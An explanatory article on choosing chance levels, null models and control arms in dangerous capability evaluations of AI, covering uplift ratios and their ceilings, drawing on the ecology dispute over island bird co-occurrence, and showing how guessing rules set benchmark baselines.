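# Choosing the Chance Baseline in Dangerous Capability Evaluations

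## What a baseline does in a dangerous capability claim

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. The harms are mostly large in scale: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI systems that act outside human control. AI companies, government institutes and outside contractors run these tests, usually before a release. Some tests are sets of exam questions. In others, the system works through a long task with software tools, experts probe it in conversation for days (red teaming), or a trial compares people who have the system with people who don't.

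*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim of dangerous capability evaluations as assessing whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, a level of ability that opens the way to severe harm. A score alone doesn't show this, so evaluators judge it against a baseline, which is a reference result such as the score expected from random guessing or the average score of human experts. Suppose a system answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. That is not much better than guessing if each question has two options, but it is remarkable if trained virologists average 22%.

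*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not always a dangerous one. Whether a constraint weakens depends on who faces it, since a state laboratory already has most of what a novice lacks.

### From a score to a decision

Developers have tied their safeguards to these results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, divides evaluations into two groups. Rule-out evaluations aim to establish that a model falls below a threshold. Rule-in evaluations aim to establish that it has crossed one, and they are harder to run because they typically involve trials with people. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical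 training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, it released the model under its stricter "ASL-3" protections without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. By September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Its *Safety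 overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should agree on their thresholds while they design a test, not debate them once it is running. The same argument applies to baselines, because someone who picks the baseline after seeing the score can make many scores look either harmless or alarming.

### Four claims, four comparisons

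A developer who reports a high score may be making any of four claims, and a comparison that supports one can be useless for the others.

The most modest claim is that the score is not luck. Its baseline is the chance level, the expected score of a stated guessing rule on that test, which depends on the test's format. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the organisation SecureBio, experts average 22.1%. In the version that Anthropic ran, a model must pick every correct statement and no wrong one. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five statements would get the whole question right one time in 32, or about 3%, so 22.1% is well above chance. On an ordinary test with four options, the same score would be below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

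A stronger claim is that the score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. Comparing the score with chance can't establish this, because a system that has memorised the answers easily beats chance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that test material may have leaked into the training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks, models could also reach very high scores by looking up or recalling the literature instead of doing the long analysis the tasks were meant to test.

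This claim should be tested against a null model, a procedure that produces the results to expect if the one mechanism under test were absent. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* explains that null models in ecology, where the idea originated, keep the known, important features of a system and leave out only the mechanism in question, which makes them harder to beat than pure random sampling. For a test that requires reading laboratory images, a null model might receive the questions and answer options without the images. If it scores nearly as well as the full system, the test has not measured image reading. Failure to beat a null model may mean that the mechanism plays no role, but it may also mean that the researchers specified the mechanism badly, collected too few observations or overlooked a confounding variable. In an AI evaluation, giving a capable model a poor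 prompt is equivalent to specifying the mechanism badly.

Another claim is that an AI system changes what people can do. No quiz can establish this, however hard it is. In its account of its red-team work, Anthropic separately compares an AI system's knowledge with that of experts, and the system's usefulness with that of the internet, the most accessible alternative. Measuring usefulness requires a control arm, the group in a study that works without the AI system. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much having the system changes what people can do.

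The last claim is that the system adds something beyond what is already available (its marginal risk). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. A trial with a control arm may not settle this claim, because the control arm can lack something that a real adversary has, such as last year's chatbot. In Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with basic internet access. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53 times in the previous round. If the control groups of the two rounds performed about equally, the newer model's advantage over the older one was 2.53 ÷ 1.53, or roughly 1.65 times. The 2.53 is the relevant figure for what Claude can do for a novice, but the 1.65 is more relevant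 to whether this particular release makes the world more dangerous.

The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, that the UK's AI institute links it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions, in comparisons without human participants.

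### Controls within a study and baselines across studies

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials or were running them. The paper distinguishes control conditions from baselines, which the literature tends to merge. It uses "control condition" for the comparison group within one study, which lets researchers attribute a difference to the AI system. It uses "baseline" for a reference point that puts the size of an effect in context, across studies or over time. In the wider sense of "baseline", a control arm is one kind of baseline, but the distinction is still useful because a study can have a suitable control and leave the wider reference point unclear.

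Their interviewees described control groups with very different resources. Some had basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others had human experts or alternative software. Two trials of the same model could both randomise participants perfectly and still report very different gains if only one control group could ask a specialist. One interviewee cited studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had automatic code completion before Copilot, so even the "without" condition includes a good deal of technology.

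Reference points also change over time. As free models improve and AI features spread into everyday software, each new system looks only slightly better than what people already have. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem because the small steps conceal a large total change. One answer is to keep the reference point fixed, as Anthropic did when it defined success in its weapons threat model relative to tools available in 2023. A fixed reference point shows the cumulative change, but by late 2026 few adversaries have only the tools of 2023, so a result measured against those tools overstates what any one new model contributes.

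### False alarms and misses

An evaluation can produce a false alarm, concluding that a capability or an uplift exists when it does not (a Type I error), or a miss, failing to detect one that does exist (a Type II error). A baseline that is too low makes a false alarm more likely, and one that is too high makes a miss more likely. For example, if researchers compare novices who have an AI system with novices who have nothing, not even a search engine, they credit the system with everything a search engine would have supplied and so exaggerate the danger.

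One of Anthropic's knowledge tests shows the risk of a high baseline. The company set the bar at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions about biological weapons, and treated the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. Claude Opus 4 fell well short of the bar, beating the experts on 17 questions. This is decent evidence that the model falls below the expert standard, but much weaker evidence on whether a novice would benefit from a source that beats experts on about half the questions. Anthropic had also collected answers from novices, and the same performance would presumably have looked more worrying when compared with theirs.

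False alarms delay useful products and obstruct legitimate users; OpenAI expected its safeguards on Astra to slow or stop some defensive security work. A miss means that a dangerous system is released without protections. Most people in the field consider misses worse, but ordinary statistical practice guards mainly against false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005, so if there were no effect, a trial would wrongly find one about once in 200 times. That rule is sensible for someone who wants to claim a benefit, but with a fixed number of participants, a stricter limit on false alarms produces more misses.

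Small trials are especially likely to miss a real effect. If a system raises the success rate at some task from 5% to 18%, a trial with ten people in each arm would average 0.5 successes in the control arm and 1.8 in the AI arm. About one time in seven, nobody in the AI arm would succeed. No statistical test could reliably detect the effect with so few people, so a report of "no significant difference" would be true but would offer almost no reassurance.

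In a rule-out evaluation, the developer has to show that the capability is absent, and doubt counts in favour of safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that benchmarks suit this approach because a poor score is a good sign that a model poses little added biological risk. A high score is ambiguous, since the questions leave out so much of the real work. Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter protections on evidence that fell well short of proof.

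### Three ways to state an uplift

Once a study has a control arm, someone has to turn two success rates into one number. Write p₀ for the success rate without the AI system and p₁ for the rate with it. The usual measures are:

- difference in success rates = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a success rate of 18% means odds of 18 to 82. "Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the success rate.

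Return to the system that lifts success from 5% to 18%. The difference is 13 percentage points. The risk ratio is 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6. The odds go from 5/95, or 0.053, to 18/82, or 0.220, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.2. When success is rare the two ratios stay close together, and people often read one as if it were the other. They separate as the control rate rises, according to the formula

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio).

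The table holds the odds ratio at the value from this example (4.17) and changes only the control rate.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Highest possible risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3 points | 4.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 18.0% | 13 points | 3.6 | 20 |
| 25% | 58.2% | 33 points | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 80.7% | 31 points | 1.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 94.3% | 14 points | 1.2 | 1.25 |

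An odds ratio of 4.2 from a base of 50% means only 1.6 times as many successes, even though the gain in percentage points is more than twice the gain from a base of 5%. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A reader could easily take that to mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. It would mean about 20%, or four times as many, if 5% of the control group had succeeded, and 82%, or 1.65 times as many, if half had.

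Medical statisticians have long dealt with this confusion. Cochrane (2022), the network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its training material that readers often misinterpret odds ratios and that a risk ratio can represent a very big or a very small change. It describes the risk difference as the easiest of the three to understand. The difference is also the most directly related to harm. If a thousand people attempt something, a rise from 5% to 18% means 130 more successes, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.36% means only two or three more, even though the risk ratio is the same. However, the difference is specific to the trial's population and task, and real attackers may start from a very different rate. Reporting both raw rates avoids most of these problems because readers can then compute any of the three measures.

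### The ceiling on "times better"

The last column of the table follows from the fact that no success rate can exceed 100%. Since p₁ is at most 1, the risk ratio is at most 1 ÷ p₀. If the control group succeeds a quarter of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 4, however capable the AI system is.

In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, this cap may have put a risk threshold out of reach. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. These are mean scores, not success rates, but the cap applies to any score with a maximum of 100%. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is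 125%. They allowed that the threshold could make sense if scores could go above 100%, which the system card leaves open.

Anthropic also stated the threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which also can't be reached from a control score of 25%. If raw uplift is the plain difference between the two scores, the score with AI would have to be 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided that difference by the score with AI. The result equals 1 − 1 ÷ (risk ratio), so 0.8 is equivalent to a risk ratio of 5, and the highest possible value from a control score of 25% is 0.75.

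Anthropic did not rely on the unreachable threshold. Claude Opus 4's result was 2.53×, below even the 2.8× line, and the company still judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Applying the threshold mechanically would have missed any dangerous capability that was there, and the problem gets worse as control groups improve. Once people without the AI system score above about 36%, the highest possible ratio drops below 2.8×, and a system that produced flawless plans every time would count as acceptable. The highest possible ratio is itself uncertain because the groups are so small. Anthropic gives the control average as 25% ± 13%, and across that range the maximum runs from about 8× down to 2.6×.

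The same limit affects comparisons between studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's 2.53× in the same table as a 4.16× gain in accuracy from a study of 57 novices. If the larger figure is a ratio of accuracies, the novices without AI cannot have scored above 24%, and no group in Anthropic's trial could have reached a ratio that high. *The upper limits of risk ratios and recommendations for reporting risk ratios* recommends that researchers check the upper limit of every ratio they report and state whether the confidence interval reaches it.

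An odds ratio has no such ceiling, so a threshold in odds can be reached from any control rate between 0 and 100%. The choice of ratio can therefore change whether a model reaches the threshold. If we treat Anthropic's average scores as success rates, purely for the arithmetic, the move from 25% to 63% is an odds ratio of 5.1. Claude Opus 4 would have exceeded the company's "5×" threshold as a ratio of odds, although no model could have reached it as a ratio of scores.

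## What ecologists learned from disputes over null models

A badly chosen baseline can determine the result of a test before anyone looks at the data. Ecologists learned this during a roughly forty-year argument about birds on islands.

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published a study of the birds of New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago, where he had data on 147 species of land birds across 50 islands. He proposed "assembly rules" for which species live together, including a rule that some pairs of species never share an island. Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove, for example, are ecologically similar and their ranges overlap, but no island in the archipelago has both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution, because the two species alternate like black and white squares. Competition for limited resources was a main part of his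 explanation.

Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff objected in 1979 that the pattern might not need explaining. With 147 species there are 10,731 possible pairs, and chance alone will keep some of them apart, particularly when both species are rare. *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing* (Zhang 2020) reconstructs their argument as a requirement that anyone who credits competition first show that the number of pairs that never meet differs from what random colonisation would produce. Otherwise, there is no strong reason to invoke competition.

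Ecologists had already made one mistake of this kind. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than the mainland, and ecologists mistook this for a sign that close relatives compete too strongly to live side by side. Any small sample of species has fewer species per genus than a large one, whether or not its members compete. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, recounts that in 1929 Maillefer worked out the expected figure for plants by drawing species from a shuffled deck of cards, and that ecologists ignored such work for decades. When they later compared real islands with random samples of the same size, the islands had slightly more species per genus than expected, the opposite of what competition theory predicts.

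### How the test works

The test starts from a table of ones and zeros called a presence-absence matrix. Each row is a species, each column is an island, and a 1 means the species lives on that island. Each row total is the number of islands a species occupies, and each column total is the number of species on an island.

*Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) sets out the procedure. The researcher first turns the theory into a prediction about the table. For competition, the usual prediction is that species share islands less often than they would if each had colonised independently. The researcher then picks a test statistic, a single number that measures the pattern, such as the number of species pairs that never share an island, and calculates it for the real table. Next, a computer shuffles the table according to a stated randomisation rule and recalculates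 the statistic, typically a thousand times. These values form the reference distribution, the range of results to expect if the null model is true. If the real value is more extreme than about 95% of them, the researcher rejects the null model.

Most of the argument was about the randomisation rule. If a computer placed species on islands entirely at random, a bare rock would receive about as many species as a large forested island. Connor and Simberloff kept much more of the real pattern and left to chance only which species occurred together. Each simulated island had as many species as the real one, and each species lived on as many islands as it really did. A species could also be placed only on islands whose species count fell within the range where observers had found it.

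Suppose two species each live on 5 of 10 islands and never share an island. The test statistic is the overlap, the number of islands that have both species, which is 0 here.

Suppose the rule fixes only the number of islands each species occupies. With species A held in place, species B can occupy 5 of the 10 islands in 252 equally likely ways, only one of which avoids species A completely. The probability of zero overlap is therefore 1/252, or about 0.4%, so luck looks like a poor explanation.

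If the null model also fixes the number of species on each island, every simulated island must have exactly one of the two species, because every real island does. The overlap is 0 in all 252 tables that fit these constraints, so the test cannot detect competition between the two birds, however strongly they compete.

| Islands with both species | Arrangements if only species totals are fixed | Arrangements if island totals are fixed too |
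|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| 1 | 25 (9.9%) | 0 |
| 2 | 100 (39.7%) | 0 |
| 3 | 100 (39.7%) | 0 |
| 4 | 25 (9.9%) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 (0.4%) | 0 |

Both columns are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. In the middle column, two birds settle independently on ten equally good islands. In the right-hand column, each island holds only one of them, and if competition is the reason, then competition is built into the test from the start. As Colwell and Winkler wrote in 1984 (quoted in McClain 2007), the comparison is never with randomness as such, only with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world".

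### A null model that contains the effect

Diamond and his colleague Michael Gilpin replied in 1982. They reanalysed the four faunas Connor and Simberloff used, found three of them grossly non-random, and argued that the test could not work on the fourth. They also objected that the method could not detect a checkerboard, the most extreme pattern competition can produce. The two-species case above is the simplest example of this problem.

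Critics of Connor and Simberloff also made a more general objection, which Zhang considers perhaps the most serious. They argued that competition had already shaped the totals that the null model held fixed, such as the number of islands each species occupied. A weak competitor may live on only five islands because a stronger rival holds the other five. A null model that gives it five islands therefore includes the effect of competition in the baseline. Colwell and Winkler named this the Narcissus effect. It leads tests to miss competition, because the real data resemble a baseline that competition has also shaped. Weiher and colleagues (1998) write that some null models of this period incorporated so much biology that they were very unlikely to give a significant result.

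Defenders of fixed totals replied, with good reason, that totals limit the pattern but usually don't determine it. Suppose four species live on four islands, with each species on two islands and two species on each island. Ninety tables fit those totals. In 72 of them, two of the six species pairs never share an island, and in the other 18, four pairs never do. So the statistic can still vary. A table this small could never give a significant result, since even the more extreme pattern comes up 20% of the time, but larger tables allow far more variation.

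Gotelli began with an artificial table that Diamond and Gilpin had offered as an example of what a good test should detect. It had 20 species on 20 sites, and 100 of the 190 species pairs never shared a site. He then swapped cells at random within each row, a few at a time, and repeated the test after each round. A good test should detect the pattern while the table is mostly intact and stop detecting it once the table is thoroughly scrambled.

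With both sets of totals fixed, the best statistic was the C score. For each pair of species, it multiplies the number of islands with only the first species by the number with only the second, then averages these products over all pairs. In the two-species case, it is 5 × 5 = 25. The test detected the pattern until about half of the table had been scrambled. Counting the pairs that never share an island worked much worse, because a single mistaken record can create or destroy a perfect checkerboard.

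This refutes the claim that fixed totals always hide exclusion, but it doesn't answer the deeper objection. If a rival has driven a species off five islands, no shuffle that preserves the species' current total can reveal that loss. Gotelli grants that this criticism may be true, but he argues that the alternatives to keeping the species totals are worse.

### A null model that leaves out too much

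Suppose 20 species live on 10 islands. Ten are rare and live on one island each, and ten are common and live on nine each. If the species are placed at random, with no competition, two rare species have a 90% chance of sharing no island. For a rare species and a common one the chance is 10%, and two common species always share at least one island. On average, about 50 of the 190 pairs share no island.

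Another null model preserves only the total number of ones, 100, and scatters them anywhere. Most species then end up on roughly five islands, and only about ten pairs share no island. An ecologist who compared the data with this model would report strong evidence of competition where there is none. The test would have detected only that some species are rarer than others, which was already known. J. B. Wilson called this source of false alarms the Jack Horner effect in 1995.

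In 1993 Fox and Brown reported a pattern in how ecologically different groups of species combine, using a null model that implicitly treated all species as equally common. When other researchers reanalysed the data with the observed frequencies and ranges, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

Gotelli measured how often null models make this error. He started from a table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands and used its totals to generate random tables in which no species affected any other. He put these through nine randomisation rules. Each rule treats the species totals in one of three ways: it ignores them, matches them on average, or fixes them exactly. It does the same with the island totals. Since Gotelli counted a result in the most extreme 5% at either end as significant, a sound rule should reject about 10% of random tables. The actual rates, averaged over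 the test statistics, were these:

| | Island totals ignored | Island totals matched on average | Island totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Species totals ignored** | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| **Species totals matched on average** | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| **Species totals fixed** | 6% | 14% | 6% |

All nine rules are logically plausible, and ecologists had published work using several of them. Six of the nine detected structure in at least 40% of tables that had none. The comparison somewhat favours the bottom row, because three of Gotelli's four ways of generating random tables preserved each species' total. He averaged across the four because he saw no way to decide in advance which kind of randomness was right. The gap between 14% and 40% is still wide.

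The result also depends on the choice of statistic. In the real finch data, 91 of the 136 species pairs never share an island. Scattering the ones freely would give about 71 such pairs, so 91 looks like clear evidence of exclusion (p = 0.001). With both totals fixed, the expected number is 89, and 91 is unremarkable (p = 0.24). The C score reverses both results. The observed score of 3.79 is well above the 2.75 expected with both totals fixed, but far below the 7.21 expected from free scattering. Gotelli gives more weight to the rules with low false-alarm rates and concludes that the finches share islands less than chance would predict, but show no particular tendency to form perfect checkerboards.

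The result also depended on the null model in a second data set, a list of the ants found in 25 pitfall traps in a Virginia field. Forty-eight pairs of species never shared a trap. A null model that matches the species and trap totals only on average gives about 20 such pairs, so 48 looks like strong evidence of exclusion (p < 0.001). When both sets of totals are fixed exactly, the expected number is 47, and 48 is no longer evidence of exclusion (p = 0.175). For standardised samples like these, Gotelli prefers a null model that fixes the species totals and treats all traps as equally likely to catch any given species. Under that model, none of his four statistics showed a significant pattern.

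Gotelli recommends running several null models and comparing the results, because that shows which assumption is responsible for a result. He admits that purists will object, since this makes any single p-value less meaningful and tempts researchers to search for the analysis they like. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) still list open problems, including how to build null models that perform well with many sites, many species pairs and spatially clustered records.

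### A real effect lost in the average

Diamond and Gilpin also complained of a dilution effect. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of ecologically similar species that use the same resources. Connor and Simberloff tested whole faunas at once, so any pairs that excluded each other were hard to detect among thousands of pairs with no reason to interact, such as a pigeon and a hawk. Unlike the argument over fixed totals, this one led to agreement. According to Zhang, Simberloff and his colleagues accepted the complaint and revised their later models.

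The agreement didn't end the dispute about the birds Diamond had studied. The Bismarck data that Collins and colleagues (2011) used to test the checkerboard rule had become available only in 2001, a quarter of a century after the claim. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*, an analysis from Diamond's side, reports that pairs sharing unusually few islands are proportionately more common among species of the same genus than among other pairs. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013) compared pairs from the same genus, pairs from the same guild and unrelated pairs, and found that they looked like a single statistical population, which would be consistent with the same biological and physical processes shaping all of them.

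The two results may be less contradictory than they seem. One analysis identifies unusual pairs, and the other compares whole groups of pairs, so a modest number of real exclusions could appear among the most unusual pairs but barely change the result for the group as a whole.

### What the better tests found

For years, ecologists had made broad claims about nature from a few tables of which bird species lived where. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species co-occurrence*, assembled 96 published tables covering plants, birds, mammals, fish, ants and other animals. The original researchers had mostly wanted to list species, so there was little reason to suspect that they had picked places where competition was strong.

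To put such different tables on one scale, Gotelli and McCabe calculated a standardised effect size:

effect size = (real value − average of the simulated values) ÷ standard deviation of the simulated values

In the two-species case with only species totals fixed, the real overlap is 0, the simulated average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the effect size is −3. If island totals are also fixed, every simulation gives the same overlap, so the standard deviation is 0 and the effect size is undefined.

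Across the 96 tables, the average effect size was 2.63 for the C score, 1.25 for the number of species pairs that never occur together, and −0.63 for the number of different species combinations. All three differed significantly from zero in the direction that Diamond's rules predict. Gotelli and McCabe had kept both sets of totals fixed, as the critics Connor and Simberloff had, and still found the pattern that Diamond had described. This makes the finding more convincing, because the main complaint against this null model was that it missed real effects.

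A departure from the null model still doesn't show that competition is the cause. Two species may rarely occur together because one needs forest and the other grassland, or because they evolved in different places and never spread. Gotelli and McCabe discuss both possibilities and say that presence-absence data alone cannot separate them. Weiher and colleagues say more generally that null models test whether species are distributed independently of each other, and that finding the mechanism takes other methods.

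### Null models and neutral models

Hubbell's neutral theory, a different kind of baseline, became popular in ecology around 2001, though many people treated it as just another null model. It assumes that all individuals in a community, whatever their species, have the same chances of giving birth, dying, migrating and founding new species. Any pattern that appears then results from drift, the random rise and fall of populations.

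In *Null versus neutral models*, Gotelli and McGill distinguish the two. A null model removes one mechanism without specifying what produced the remaining pattern. It usually keeps real differences between species, such as how widespread each one is. The neutral model removes those differences and proposes how communities actually form. Because it is a scientific theory that can be wrong, ecologists need to test it against a simpler null model before using it as a baseline for anything else.

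The two kinds of model also differ statistically. The constraints in a typical null model, such as row and column totals, come straight from the data. The neutral model needs rates of migration and speciation that ecologists can almost never measure, so they usually choose the values that fit the data best. A baseline fitted this way will match the data well whether or not it is true, so researchers will too often fail to reject it. When Ricklefs estimated the total population of tropical American trees independently and combined it with Hubbell's figure for diversity, the model implied, implausibly, that an average tree species would die out after nine generations.

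Geneticists have a measured baseline for neutral change, and ecologists have found no equivalent. Some changes in DNA do not alter the protein that a gene produces, so they accumulate almost entirely by drift. Geneticists use the rate of these changes as their baseline and treat anything above it as evidence of selection.

### Carrying the lessons over to AI

All of these errors have counterparts in AI evaluation. In the earlier example of a test about laboratory images, the null model receives the questions but not the images. If the questions describe what the images show, the null model will do nearly as well as the full system. An evaluator might then conclude that the system cannot read images, even though the test never required it to. This is the Narcissus effect, and it also occurs in trials with people when members of the control arm get AI help that the researchers didn't intend.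 The Jack Horner effect appears when the baseline leaves out some trivial regularity, for instance when a guessing rule treats all answers as equally likely on a test where they aren't.

Dilution may be the easiest of these errors to overlook, because a large test looks more rigorous than a small one. Suppose a biology test has 500 questions, and only 20 of them concern a step that holds back would-be attackers. A new model raises the score on those 20 from 30% to 80% but scores the same on the rest. The ten extra correct answers raise the overall score by 2 percentage points. At a score of around 60%, the standard error on 500 questions is also about 2 points, so the change would look like noise. On the 20 questions alone, the rise from 6 correct answers to 16 would be hard to miss.

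Capability evaluations can have the same problem as fitted neutral models. If an evaluator tunes a simple baseline on the same questions used to score it, the baseline will look stronger than it is. This makes the AI system's advantage look smaller, so the evaluator is more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Tuning the baseline on separate questions avoids this.

Evaluators have one large advantage over ecologists, however, because they can collect data from a real control group. Zhang points out that ecologists use null models because they cannot find a real archipelago without competition. The control group in a drug trial supplies real data about what happens without the drug, whereas a null model supplies only simulated data, whose value depends on whether the simulation removed the right thing. Zhang therefore argues that a null model is no substitute for a control group and is useful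 mainly for challenging a scientist's hunch that a pattern could not have arisen by chance.

Evaluators can test claims about what AI lets people do by running a trial with a control arm. When they can afford such a trial, a simulated novice, or an estimate of what a novice would probably manage, is a poor replacement for it.

An evaluator interpreting exam scores is closer to the ecologist's position, because nobody can randomly assign a finished model to have seen or not seen the answers during training, and retraining it without them is usually too expensive. But the evaluator can still write new questions, as OpenAI did with its second exploit test, while an ecologist who doubts the Bismarck data has no way to create a new set of islands to study.

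## Random guessing and the most common answer

Most tests allow several guessing rules, each with its own chance level, but evaluators often report that a model scored "above random" as if there were only one level. On one large biology test, two rules that ignore the questions score 8% and 44%.

### How the format sets the chance level

On a question with k options and one correct answer, a random guess is correct with probability 1/k. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this rule to WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 four-option questions on chemical knowledge relevant to weapons. The chance level is 25%, and Beam, the company's open-weight language model, scored 62.4%.

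When the number of options, k, varies between questions, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions. Dividing one by the average number of options gives a result that is too low. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, blind guessing scores (50% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 30%, but one divided by the average of six options is 17%. Most tests vary less than this. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a chance level of 25.04%, so at least some of its questions must have fewer than four options. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 22.6% for the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test of false beliefs.

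Chance levels are much lower for select-all-that-apply questions marked by exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Tossing a coin for each of k statements gets them all right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, however many of the statements are true. The version of the Virology Capabilities Test that Reflection ran has four to ten statements per question. If each number of statements were equally common, the chance level would be about 1.8%, the average of 1/16, 1/32 and so on down to 1/1,024.

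A guesser who knows how many statements are true does much better. Five statements form ten possible pairs, so someone who knows that exactly two are true and picks a pair at random scores 10%.

| Statements | Coin toss for each | Knows that two are true |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
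| **Average** | **1.8%** | **6.7%** |

A model that scored 6% on such a test would be at more than three times the coin-toss level, but below someone who guessed knowing only how many options are usually correct. Some exams disclose that number. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, describe two question types at a German dental school, "Pick-N" questions, which state how many options to select, and "multiple true-false" questions, which don't. An evaluator who discloses the number, or always uses the same one, should use the higher chance level.

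Knowing the number of correct options also helps a model that has some real knowledge. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,604 select-all questions and found that most picked too few options. When three models were given the number of correct options with each question, their average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. Pure guessing could not have gained that much. A model that is sure of two options and unsure of a third can use the number to decide whether to select the third.

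Exact-match scoring also understates partial knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets 33% of five-statement questions fully right and 11% of ten-statement ones. On the text-only virology questions, human experts averaged 21.1% and Beam 52%. If every question had five statements, those scores would correspond to about 73% and 88% of individual statements judged correctly, with a chance level of 50%. Kanzow and colleagues found that the same answers to multiple true-false questions averaged 51% with all-or-nothing marking and 86% with equal credit for each statement.

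### The majority baseline

Guessing uniformly at random among k options gives an expected score of 1/k, even when some options are correct more often than others. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) gives a short proof. The guess is independent of the answer key, so it matches the correct option with probability 1/k whichever option that is. But always giving the same answer scores that answer's share of the key, and the highest such score is the majority baseline.

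*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) introduces RippleBench-WMDP-Bio, a test for studying unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the test's 352,961 four-option questions from Wikipedia articles and made B or C the correct answer far too often. The answer is A in 10.2% of questions, B in 37.6%, C in 44.1% and D in 8.1%. Answering C every time, without reading the questions, therefore scores 44.1%. A model that scored 40% would be well above the usual 25% chance baseline but still do worse than that.

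Rinberg and colleagues point out that the skew matters for absolute accuracy, but argue that it doesn't affect their before-and-after comparisons because the model answers the same questions both times. This is true only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses. If two models lost all their knowledge, and one then always answered C while the other always answered D, their measured losses would differ by 36 percentage points.

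Some models favor a particular answer position. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) found that GPT-2, an early language model, was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, found the same kind of bias in newer small models. Among those scoring near chance, one mostly picked D, another C and a third B. Worked examples in the prompt removed most of the bias in some stronger models, but not in the ones that were guessing.

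The usual remedy is to shuffle the options so that each letter is correct equally often. Running the test in two orders also shows whether a model's answers depend on position. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared two orders of a law school admission test using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions a model got right in one order and wrong in the other. Shuffling does not remove clues in the wording of the options, which need a different baseline.

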